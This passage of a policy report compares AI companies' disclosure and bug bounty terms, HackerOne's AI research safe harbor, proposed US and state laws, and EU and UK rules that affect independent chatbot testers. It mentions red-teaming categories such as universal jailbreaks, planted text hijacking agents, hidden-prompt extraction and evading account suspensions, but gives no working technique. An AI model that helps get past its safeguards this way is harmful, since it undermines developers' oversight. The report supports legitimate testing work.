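Longpre and colleagues would recognize some nonprofits with a record of trusted research, such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, but Stanford HAI's 2025 brief still limits account protection to "vetted researchers". Longpre said in his talk that researchers without connections to leading labs were often the most afraid of losing their accounts. A registration system that relied on institutions would help these researchers least. Partner organizations could sponsor outsiders, and appeals could depend on the quality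 of the research plan instead of the tester's employer. The Knight Institute's approach, which protects projects rather than people, would be better still, but it is harder to apply quickly when a company is deciding whether to suspend an account.

### Voluntary promises and missing evidence

Companies do not have to adopt the proposal, and one that did could later withdraw its commitments. A tester who had relied on a published promise would have a good argument that it still covered completed tests, but not future ones. Klyman and colleagues reported that some companies supported the idea while many of their legal teams were wary, and that several had said they would not change their policies until the government required it. Stanford HAI's brief therefore recommends that policymakers require safe harbors if companies do not adopt them.

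In *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues consider voluntary promises a useful start, because companies that handle outside reports learn how to fix the problems they describe. This is plausible, and a published promise also gives researchers something specific to cite when a company suspends their accounts.

Nobody knows how large the benefits or the harms would be. Longpre and colleagues believe that the benefits of wider testing would outweigh the harm from any added misuse, but they acknowledge that the trade-offs need more empirical study and that their proposal needs to engage more with counterarguments. A company that adopted a safe harbor could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how many researchers used it, how many flaws they reported and how often someone falsely claimed its protection.

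## What companies and bug bounty platforms now promise testers

Almost three years after researchers asked AI companies for safe harbors, the legal promises that large developers publish still mainly protect people who look for security flaws. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives biased or dangerous answers usually gets little more than an address for reports. In January 2026, HackerOne published a safe harbor that would cover many such tests, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

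### The promises of early 2024

When Longpre and colleagues made their proposal, Anthropic and Meta limited their safe harbors to security research and kept sole discretion over them. Two other companies went further, according to the researchers' post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers disclosed vulnerabilities appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research".

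The word "academic" would have helped a university team more than a newsroom or a campaign group. Neither phrase appears in the disclosure policy that OpenAI updated in November 2025. In that policy, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and leaves the detailed rules to its bounty program on Bugcrowd. Testers should check that the program's rules still contain the 2024 wording before relying on it.

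In February 2025, a year after OpenAI's change, Stanford HAI still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

### Six companies compared

The table covers the disclosure and bounty policies of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and five companies discussed earlier. Google's entries reflect its rules as of early 2025, and xAI's as of February 2026. A dash means the company leaves the point to more detailed program terms.

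| | Harmful or biased output | Promise not to sue | Account protection | Who judges good faith | Publication | Testers who did not register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Out of scope | Yes | None | Anthropic alone | After Anthropic's written confirmation | Bounty requires a HackerOne email address |
| Google | Out of scope | None in its bounty rules | No guarantee of restoration | No good-faith test | After reasonable notice | No registration rule, but no legal promise |
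| Meta | Out of scope | Yes | None | Meta alone | After reasonable time for a fix | Covered for security testing |
| Microsoft | Copilot bounty is for security flaws | Separate legal safe harbor | — | — | Coordinated with Microsoft | — |
| OpenAI | Some safety flaws, but not ordinary jailbreaks | In 2024, included academic safety research | — | — | In 2023, only after OpenAI's approval | — |
| xAI | Separate address for reports | None in its guidelines | None in its guidelines | — | — | Guidelines call for a HackerOne email address |

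### Harmful answers and bounty programs

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities such as misconfigured servers. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and responses. But Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. A tester who does so gives Anthropic evidence of a probable breach of its usage policy. Anthropic has little reason to sue someone who helps it, but it makes no clear promise that it won't act on that evidence.

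Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly exclude jailbreaks and false answers that a user produces in their own session, and direct such reports to a separate channel. Extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions can qualify for a reward only if the instructions contain sensitive information. The dedicated AI bounty that Google launched in October 2025 also excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Meta includes its chatbot site, meta.ai, in its bounty but wants reports of privacy and security flaws, such as a way to extract a model's training data.

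Bounty programs work best for flaws that engineers can reproduce and fix, but chatbots can produce bad answers in countless ways. This is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a much weaker reason to withhold a promise not to sue, because a company can make that promise without paying anyone.

OpenAI has the broadest public program of the six. In March 2026, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). For example, the program covers attacks in which planted text takes over a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that rewards go up to $7,500 and that the program follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions.

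That program still excludes jailbreaks, along with content policy workarounds that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. CCDH's discovery that a child could register for ChatGPT without an age check might have qualified, because adding an age check is a discrete fix. CCDH's count of harmful API responses probably would not have qualified.

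The program also accepts reports of ways to bypass anti-automation controls or evade a suspension, which a large audit of the app might need to do. But OpenAI is offering to pay for information about the weakness, which is different from permission to keep exploiting it throughout a study.

### What the promises contain

Of these companies, Meta publishes the most detailed promise. Its bounty *Terms & conditions* authorize security testing under the CFAA and waive conflicting terms of service for that purpose. If a researcher follows the rules, Meta will not sue, bring a circumvention claim or complain to the police. If someone else takes legal action, Meta will also tell the public or a court that it authorized the work. These are most of the legal commitments that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but Meta limits them to security research and decides "in its sole discretion" whether the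 researcher complied.

Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research or disclosure that, "in our sole determination", follows its policy in good faith. The promise does not expressly authorize the research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) or waive Anthropic's terms of service.

Google's general bounty rules contain no promise not to sue testers and require that testing "must not violate any law". Google also recommends opening a separate account for testing, because it cannot guarantee that it will restore an account it disables over a test. This helps a security researcher, who can then lose a test account without losing years of email, but not an audit team whose experiment depends on particular accounts.

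Microsoft applies a separate legal safe harbor to its bounties. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for security vulnerabilities in the company's AI assistant. xAI gives a separate contact address for jailbreaks and other model safety problems, but warns in its guidelines that people take part in its bounty at their own risk.

Companies outside this group have written stronger promises for ordinary software. IBM (2025) treats good-faith security research as authorized and waives conflicting terms. It does not claim sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. GitHub, the code-hosting service, promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. An AI company could adopt similar wording and replace "security research" with a broader term.

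### Conditions that would spoil an audit

Even if Anthropic brought harmful answers within its safe harbor, auditors would struggle to meet the other conditions. Under its bounty rules, which it updated in May 2026, participants must test for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting potential vulnerabilities, whereas academics and journalists usually also want to publish. Participants must also avoid tools that generate substantial traffic, and they must not "retain any data" they collect. Anthropic probably had customers' private data in mind, but the wording could also cover a chatbot's answers, which auditors have to keep in order to compare them.

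Participants must also create their accounts with an email address from HackerOne and attach their HackerOne username to their requests, which lets Anthropic recognize every test as it happens. This makes sense for testing a server's security, because the server responds in much the same way to everyone. But it removes the main advantage of auditing through an ordinary account, which is that the company can't tell the auditor from any other customer.

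Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. It says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for its reply. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that when OpenAI's bounty began, researchers had to keep flaws confidential until the company authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

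A tester whose work falls outside these policies has less protection but more freedom to disclose findings. For example, if biased answers are not a "vulnerability" under Anthropic's rules, the duty to keep vulnerabilities confidential does not clearly cover those answers.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt. It addresses the gap that the Justice Department's policy leaves for AI research.

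HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The tester must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the information primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. Unlike the Justice Department's definition of security research, the statement does not require the tester to act "solely" for research, so a journalist who also wants a story has a better claim to protection under it.

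The definition fits dangerous advice more easily than political favoritism. If a company had deliberately made its chatbot favor one party, it could argue that the result was intended and not a flaw. The tester could reply that hidden favoritism is a flaw to users, but would still have to show how the findings promoted safety.

A company that adopts the statement makes these commitments:

- It treats the research as authorized.
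- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from terms that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue or report the tester, even for bypassing technological measures that protect the system.
- If someone else takes legal action, it will make known on request that the research was done in good faith.

This comes closer than any of the six companies' own promises to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. It also avoids their draft's mistake of authorizing only "security research". But it contains no technical safe harbor, so a company could honor every commitment and still close the tester's accounts.

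The tester must report the research to the company while its program is active. HackerOne warns that demanding payment for findings, causing unnecessary damage or copying a system to build a competitor may fall outside the definition.

The protection covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. For example, a bank that builds a customer service chatbot on an OpenAI model could authorize tests of its chatbot but not of OpenAI's systems, and it could not stop OpenAI from objecting to the testers' prompts.

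HackerOne's guidance for customers adds two rules that address the problem of sole discretion. A company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and if it disagrees with the researcher, both should look to best practices and standards. The company also may not retroactively withdraw protection from research that already qualified. These would be valuable rights, but they appear in the guidance rather than the statement, and they are described in terms of security research. A company could argue that it adopted only the statement, though the tester could answer that the guidance shows what adopting the statement means.

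HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI research. Once a company opts in, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. Opting in does not widen the program's scope, so a company could display the AI research badge while listing jailbreaks and harmful answers as out of scope. A tester would then have to argue that the broader safe harbor statement overrides those exclusions.

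HackerOne mentioned Anthropic as a customer in its announcement but named no AI developer as an adopter. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty rules from May 7, 2026, the entries for the AI safe harbor and the security safe harbor are both blank. Anthropic had adopted the security safe harbor in an earlier disclosure program, which it closed to new reports on May 7. xAI also runs its bounty through HackerOne, and its February 2026 guidelines do not mention the AI safe harbor. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, so it could not select the safe harbor in HackerOne's settings, but it could still publish equivalent wording.

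### Arranged access

AI companies have been more willing to expand access that they arrange themselves. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers. OpenAI selects them through an application process and commissions them for particular projects. Some members work as few as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI program for work on subjects such as safety and misuse.

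Some of the largest rewards are for finding biological safety failures. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty into a continuing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The program pays for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats every test in a set of biological safety tests. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience. Those accepted must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

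Anthropic has run similar contests. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. Participants may prevent serious harm, but they learn about a future product rather than the one customers are using. Testing under the adjusted safeguards for verified specialists, described earlier, does not show what ordinary customers get either.

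In October 2026, Anthropic went much further with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. The company gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

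OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can examine internal systems that customers never see, and they have much better publication rights than someone bound by a nondisclosure agreement. But the permission covers only particular people doing agreed work, not a graduate student or reporter who opens an account without telling the company. Even an embedded evaluator would have to check whether the agreement allowed an unannounced test from a personal account.

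### Enforcing a promise in court

No court appears to have decided whether someone who tests an AI system can enforce a published safe harbor. The promise would probably be most useful as a defense. If Meta sued a security researcher for breach of contract, for example, the researcher could point to Meta's waiver of the relevant terms.

The researcher could argue that the safe harbor was a contract, in which the company offered not to sue anyone who followed its rules and the researcher accepted by following them and reporting a flaw. If the court found no contract, the researcher could invoke promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a clear promise when someone has reasonably and foreseeably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. It would therefore help a tester to save a dated copy of the policy before starting and record the decision to rely on it.

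Sole discretion makes both arguments harder, because Anthropic could respond that it never determined that the tester had acted in good faith, so its promise never took effect. California law generally requires parties to a contract to deal in good faith, which might stop a company from denying protection merely because a report embarrassed it. But courts are reluctant to override an express grant of discretion.

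Meta's authorization under the CFAA may be more dependable than its promise not to sue. Meta grants the authorization in a separate sentence, and it does not depend on a later decision about the researcher's conduct. A researcher could cite it against a prosecutor as well as against Meta. It covers only security testing of the products in Meta's program and does not permit access to another person's data without consent.

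Companies can also change their policies. Meta reserves the right to cancel or modify its program at any time. If Anthropic changes its policy, vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed stay under the old one, but a tester who is halfway through a project may have to meet the new rules.

Suing over a broken promise would rarely be worthwhile. xAI, for example, limits what a bounty participant can recover from it to $200 in direct damages, far less than a lawsuit would cost. If a company never promised to keep an account open, a suspended tester has no such promise to enforce.

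### The worked example under these policies

If the chatbot in the worked example were Claude, Anthropic's safe harbor would not cover the university team, because political favoritism is a problem with the model's responses and the policy excludes such problems. Registering all 40 accounts through HackerOne would not bring the study within the bounty rules, because the subject would still be out of scope, and it would let Anthropic know which accounts to watch.

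A team testing OpenAI's services for political favoritism would have its best chance of protection under the 2024 safe harbor for "academic model safety research", if the bounty rules still contain it. The team would have to argue that its test is safety research and that the safe harbor overrides the usage policy's ban on unsolicited safety testing. The Safety Bug Bounty is a poor fit because favoritism has no obvious discrete fix. Google and Meta would treat the results as feedback about content.

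The team would be much better off if the developer had adopted HackerOne's statement and included model behavior in its program's scope. The statement's exemption from conflicting terms should then cover the script, the multiple accounts and the batch of requests for political misinformation, if the team qualified as doing good-faith AI research. The team would have to send its findings to the company, but the statement does not require it to announce the test beforehand. It should check the program's own rules on publication before it starts.

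Opening new accounts after the suspensions would still be risky. The team could argue that the company had authorized the research and had promised not to sue over bypassed technological measures. The company could answer that the suspension, or a later letter, withdrew permission for further testing. HackerOne tells researchers to ask before doing anything the policy does not clearly address, which would include opening new accounts here.

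Without a safe harbor, the team could ask the developer for written permission before the study. Clear permission would protect the team better than most published policies do, but the developer would then know to expect a test. A refusal would be worse than silence, because the developer could later use it as evidence that the team knew it lacked permission. The team might reasonably decide not to ask and instead send the developer its results shortly before publication. This would give the developer a chance to correct mistakes and the team evidence of good faith, though it would not create a safe harbor.

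## Protection for testers in statutes and regulation

Most AI developers have promised testers little, but a legislature can bind every developer, including those that refused to adopt a safe harbor. It can also remove criminal liability, which no company can do, and forbid companies from closing testers' accounts in retaliation. No US statute yet gives this protection to people who test chatbots through ordinary accounts. The closest rule in force is a European code of practice, but its ban on retaliation is written for evaluators the developer has selected.

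### What a statute can add

The Justice Department's charging policy discourages prosecutions for violating terms of service, but the department can withdraw it and defendants cannot rely on it in court. If Congress wrote the same rule into the CFAA, a judge would have to dismiss a charge that the rule excluded.

States can do less because they cannot remove federal liability under the CFAA or Section 1201. California could narrow its own computer crime statute and void contract clauses that ban good-faith testing. OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law in their US consumer terms, so such a change could help testers well beyond the state.

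Retaliation is harder to legislate against. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, bars developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Violations of a similar rule for outside testers would be hard to prove, because a company could say it closed a tester's account for breaching its usage policy and not because of the tester's report. Lawmakers could avoid that dispute by barring companies from suspending accounts for any conduct the safe harbor covers, whatever the motive.

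### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

The most useful American drafting model comes from the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Congress did not pass. The bill's main purpose was to let researchers request data from social media companies through the National Science Foundation. *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* (Perrino, 2023) traces it from a 2021 draft to its formal introduction in 2022 and its reintroduction in June 2023.

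Section 8 of the version before the U.S. Congress in 2023 contains a separate safe harbor that closely resembles the Knight Institute's draft. "No civil claim will lie, nor will any criminal liability accrue" against a person who collects certain information for a news or research project, if the project meets much the same conditions on public purpose, privacy and technical burden. The person may use the information only to inform the public, and anyone who opens research accounts must take reasonable measures to avoid misleading the platform's users.

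The Federal Trade Commission would define the details, but the bill would require it to protect at least automated collection and research accounts. The bill defines research accounts as accounts created and used solely for a qualifying project and kept no longer than necessary. The commission also could not exclude information merely because people must log in to see it.

Much of this would suit chatbot testers. The safe harbor covers "any person", so a freelance journalist would not need a university's backing. It does not exclude someone who has received a cease-and-desist letter. The condition about misleading people concerns other users, and a tester who talks only to a chatbot does not mislead them.

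The bill's scope is the main obstacle. Klyman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the safe harbor probably excluded generative AI services such as OpenAI's API, and they asked Congress to include them. The word "collecting" might also not cover red teaming, because a red teamer prompts a model to write something new rather than copying posts that already exist. A company could argue that the safe harbor protects saving the model's answer but not prompting the model for it.

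The safe harbor also leaves researchers' accounts open to closure. A summary from the office of Sen. Coons, the bill's sponsor, called it a "limited legal safe harbor", and another part of the 2023 text preserves a platform's ability to respond to "malicious or deceptive activities". A company could cite that provision when closing an account opened under an invented name. Closing the account would end the test, even though the company could not sue the researcher for collecting data through it.

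### A narrower draft from 2025

U.S. Senator Chris Coons later drafted a shorter safe harbor as an amendment to a bill on the sexual exploitation of children. *Establishing a Safe Harbor for Research on Platforms* would stop a platform from suing over qualifying research even if the researcher had broken its terms of service. It would also establish that such research does not, by itself, count as accessing a platform without authorization or exceeding authorized access. That would settle, for the projects it covers, the question about contracts that the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*.

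The amendment has no general bar on criminal liability, so prosecutors could still bring charges under laws that do not depend on authorization. In other respects, it is more protective than the 2023 bill. It expressly covers accounts designed to observe what a platform recommends to minors, the social media counterpart of CCDH's teenage personas. Government agencies also could not force a researcher to hand over information about a person they were investigating.

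The amendment would not cover chatbots. It defines a platform as a service that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content", and ChatGPT is not a forum. Changing that definition would not be enough, because the amendment protects the collection of advertisements and publicly available information, and an AI company could argue that an answer written for one customer was never available to the public. A version for AI would have to cover services that generate content on request and protect the collection of prompts and answers in a research account.

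### Three federal bills on advanced AI

Members of Congress put forward three major proposals on advanced AI in the second half of 2026, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who does the testing:

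| Proposal | Who tests | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give official testers arranged access. To become an official tester, an organization would need a license and would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. A new Commerce Department official would grant the licenses, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Representative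 Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks earlier, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had published an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but not protection for outsiders who test a service without an invitation. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not mention such protection either.

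Outside testers would still be needed because official evaluators would be looking for different things. The July FRONTIER text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives one 13-year-old a dangerous diet plan falls far below that threshold, as does one that favors a political party.

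The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking for comments, so they could add a safe harbor. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and Representative Sara Jacobs called hers "a floor – not a ceiling". A state that protected testers could probably keep its rule if one of these bills passed.

In the defense policy law for 2024, Congress ordered the Defense Department to develop a bug bounty inviting outsiders to test the AI models it was adopting. Klyman and colleagues noted that the program covered only security vulnerabilities, and they drafted language to add "unsafe model behaviors". That change would help people test the military's systems but not the chatbots that the public uses.

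### Bills that could make testing riskier

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some senators in October 2026 to hold both the makers and the users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for misuse.

Whether such a law applied to testers would depend on how it defined misuse. If it required harm, or intent to cause harm, a red teamer who got a chatbot to write attack code and then reported the result would not be liable. If obtaining the code were enough, the same tester could be liable without running it. The senators' stated concerns are cyberattacks by rogue AI agents and similar harms, so requiring harm would fit their purpose.

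A law against distillation could unintentionally cover testers, because an audit can look much like an attempt to copy a model. The university team in the worked example would violate a ban based on the number of prompts or accounts, but not a ban on using the answers to train a rival model. Sanctions aimed only at foreign companies would not apply to most academics either, but they could still lead developers to watch for large batches of prompts and suspend more accounts.

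### Ten state bills and Connecticut's definition

States have moved faster than Congress, but they have regulated developers without protecting researchers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for people who report security flaws, examined ten bills in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found that the ten bills create no offense for researchers but also contain no safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses a frontier model (one of the most advanced models).

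The review mainly covers people who use a model as a tool, for example to look for weaknesses in a client's network with the client's permission, while CCDH and the university team test the model itself. The bills could indirectly affect both groups in the same way. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and most of the bills count cyberattacks among those risks. That duty gives developers another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, and most of the bills give them no reason to ask whether the user has permission.

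Disclose.io presents this effect as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The legal thresholds are also far above the harm an ordinary security test would cause. Michigan's bill, for instance, concerns incidents with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But developers design their filters around what a model could help someone do, and a single question is not enough to determine how much damage would follow.

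Connecticut's law handles authorization best. As Disclose.io explains, it counts access to a computer or network as a cyberattack only if the person lacked permission or exceeded it and the access also corrupted data or a system or made them less available. If a bank hires someone to test its network, the test is not a cyberattack, even if the tester uses an AI model and briefly takes a server offline.

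The definition is still much weaker than a safe harbor, which would forbid the developer to treat the test as misuse. The definition only determines which risks a developer must plan for, so the developer need not count the bank's test among them. It does not stop the developer from refusing the tester's prompts, closing the account or suing.

The definition helps even less with an unannounced test of a chatbot. Asking a chatbot political questions impairs nothing and would not be a cyberattack under Connecticut's law, even without permission. The tester's problem is that the AI company has not agreed to the test, and the law does not require it to.

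### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone further than the United States, through a voluntary code. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter contains two sets of rules on independent external evaluators.

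The first applies when a developer assesses a model's risks. The developer must generally bring in outside evaluators who know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. It does not need them if it has searched and found nobody qualified, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

The second applies to models already on the market and matters more to independent testers. A developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version it has released, to the model's written reasoning, if any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators. It must not train its models on the evaluators' prompts or the answers without permission, which removes one way a first round of tests can spoil a second.

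The code then bars legal and technical retaliation against evaluators for their testing or publication. The ban on technical retaliation should cover account suspensions, which makes this protection much stronger than the American company promises described earlier. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure policy, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. A finding reported on September 15 of an American election year could therefore appear in late October, before the vote.

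The ban on retaliation appears to protect only evaluators the developer has given access to. A reporter who opens an account without telling anyone has not applied under the developer's criteria. The text ties the rule to people the developer chose, though the reporter could argue that the rule is meant to protect independent testing in general.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise about retaliation. Meta refused to sign, so it has not made that promise, though it still has to comply with the AI Act.

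Enforcement is also indirect. The code is not a contract between a developer and its evaluators, so an evaluator who lost an account might have no claim in court but could complain to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying duties in the AI Act. A developer that ignored the code would find it harder to show that it had met those duties.

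### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Stanford HAI says EU lawmakers have already required protection for independent research on social media. The rule, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, is better described as a right of access than as a safe harbor. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

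It gives researchers two ways to get data. Those at a research organization can ask a national regulator to vet them and then require a company to provide internal data. A wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on a service without that vetting. Both groups must be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children.

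The second route has already limited what companies can put in their terms. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including through terms that barred eligible researchers from scraping. Article 40 does not expressly grant immunity from lawsuits, but a company that sued over research it was legally required to allow would have a weak case.

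Article 40 covers a chatbot only if it belongs to a designated service. X is a designated service, and Grok's public replies there are part of it. ChatGPT was not on the Commission's original lists. In 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had far more monthly users in the EU than the 45 million threshold for designation, and the Commission began to consider designating it.

Designation would help an auditor less than it seems. The easier route covers only public data, which excludes private conversations with a chatbot. A vetted researcher could ask for internal records, such as statistics on how the service answers questions about elections. Those records might be more informative than 4,000 test prompts, but the company would supply them and the researcher could not check them independently. Article 40 does not give anyone a right to open invented accounts.

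### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

British testers have less protection from prosecution than Americans do. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use a computer to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. The act has no defense for research in the public interest, and *Van Buren* does not apply in Britain.

An AI company could argue that its customers have permission to ask ordinary questions but not to conduct safety tests. The best answer relies on a 1999 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, about an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customers' accounts but opened others. The judges focused on which data the employee had authority to see. By that reasoning, a tester who receives only answers to their own prompts has a good argument that they saw nothing forbidden.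 That argument could still fail, and a defendant would have to make it in a criminal court.

Security researchers have spent years campaigning for a defense in the statute. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister at the time, said that the government was considering one for experts who find and report vulnerabilities, if they met certain safeguards. Until Parliament enacts a defense, testers have to rely on prosecutors' judgment. Like American policy, a defense limited to vulnerabilities would not cover testing for problems such as political favoritism, which is not a security flaw.

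### Tests that produce illegal material

Some tests are legally risky because of what the model might produce. The clearest example is testing whether an image generator will make sexual images of children. In both Britain and the United States, making or possessing realistic images of this kind can be a serious crime even if a computer generated them. Companies cannot waive these laws, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that its proposed safe harbors would not cover research that is already illegal.

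The law therefore obstructs the people trying to prevent the harm. A developer cannot simply test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. Even if the system refuses, the attempt can also be a crime.

In November 2025, the British government proposed to solve this through a scheme it added to the Crime and Policing Bill. The scheme would let ministers designate AI developers and child protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under set conditions. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The foundation had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated child abuse material in 2025, up from 199 in 2024.

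The scheme cannot protect anyone until regulations are made, and it will then protect only testers whom ministers have authorized. A journalist or academic who ran the same test without authorization would have no defense under it. This limit is sensible, because a general exception for good faith would give offenders an easy excuse, and an image can harm a real child whose face appears in it whatever the tester intended. But it leaves the public relying on a few approved organizations. Authorization also covers only criminal liability, so a service could still suspend the account used for an unannounced test.

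The main US federal statute on such images has no exception for research and no procedure for authorizing testers. It provides a defense to a possession charge if a person had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This defense could help a tester who received one unexpectedly, but it would not protect a planned series of tests, and it does not apply to a charge of producing the images.

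An unauthorized tester can check related abilities without requesting illegal material. For example, an image service that makes both sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two. Such results are useful evidence of a risk, but they cannot show whether the service's filters would block the combination.

### The worked example under the strongest rules

The European code gives the university team the strongest protection now in force, but only if the developer has selected the team as an outside evaluator. The team could apply by arguing that a chatbot that adjusts its answers to a user's politics might manipulate voters. That risk fits one of the code's main categories, harmful manipulation of large numbers of people, though the developer might reply that favoritism alone is not manipulation.

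If the developer accepted, the team could send its prompts by script through whatever access it received. The requests for political misinformation should also be acceptable as long as the team kept the answers from spreading. The developer could not punish the team for publishing an embarrassing result and could not normally delay the report for more than 30 business days.

The 40 ordinary accounts are a harder case. The code bars retaliation over the evaluators' "testing", and the team could argue that this covers tests of the app as well as tests through the access it was given. The developer could answer that it had agreed only to the latter. If an automated filter suspended eight accounts, that would not obviously be retaliation, since nobody at the company knew who owned them. If the company refused to restore them after the team had identified itself and explained the test, that would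 look much more like retaliation.

The 2023 American bill would protect the team better in court if Congress passed it and extended it to chatbots. The team would not need anyone's approval, and the bill would protect its use of invented profiles, multiple accounts and a script. Its 4,000 prompts would hardly burden a major AI service. The forbidden prompts would also be protected if the law covered asking for an answer as well as saving it.

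The bill would also be the first rule to protect the team's return after suspension. It protects the creation of research accounts and makes no exception for people the company has told to leave, so the team could open new accounts without facing a lawsuit or a criminal charge over the data it collected. The company could still close each new account it found.
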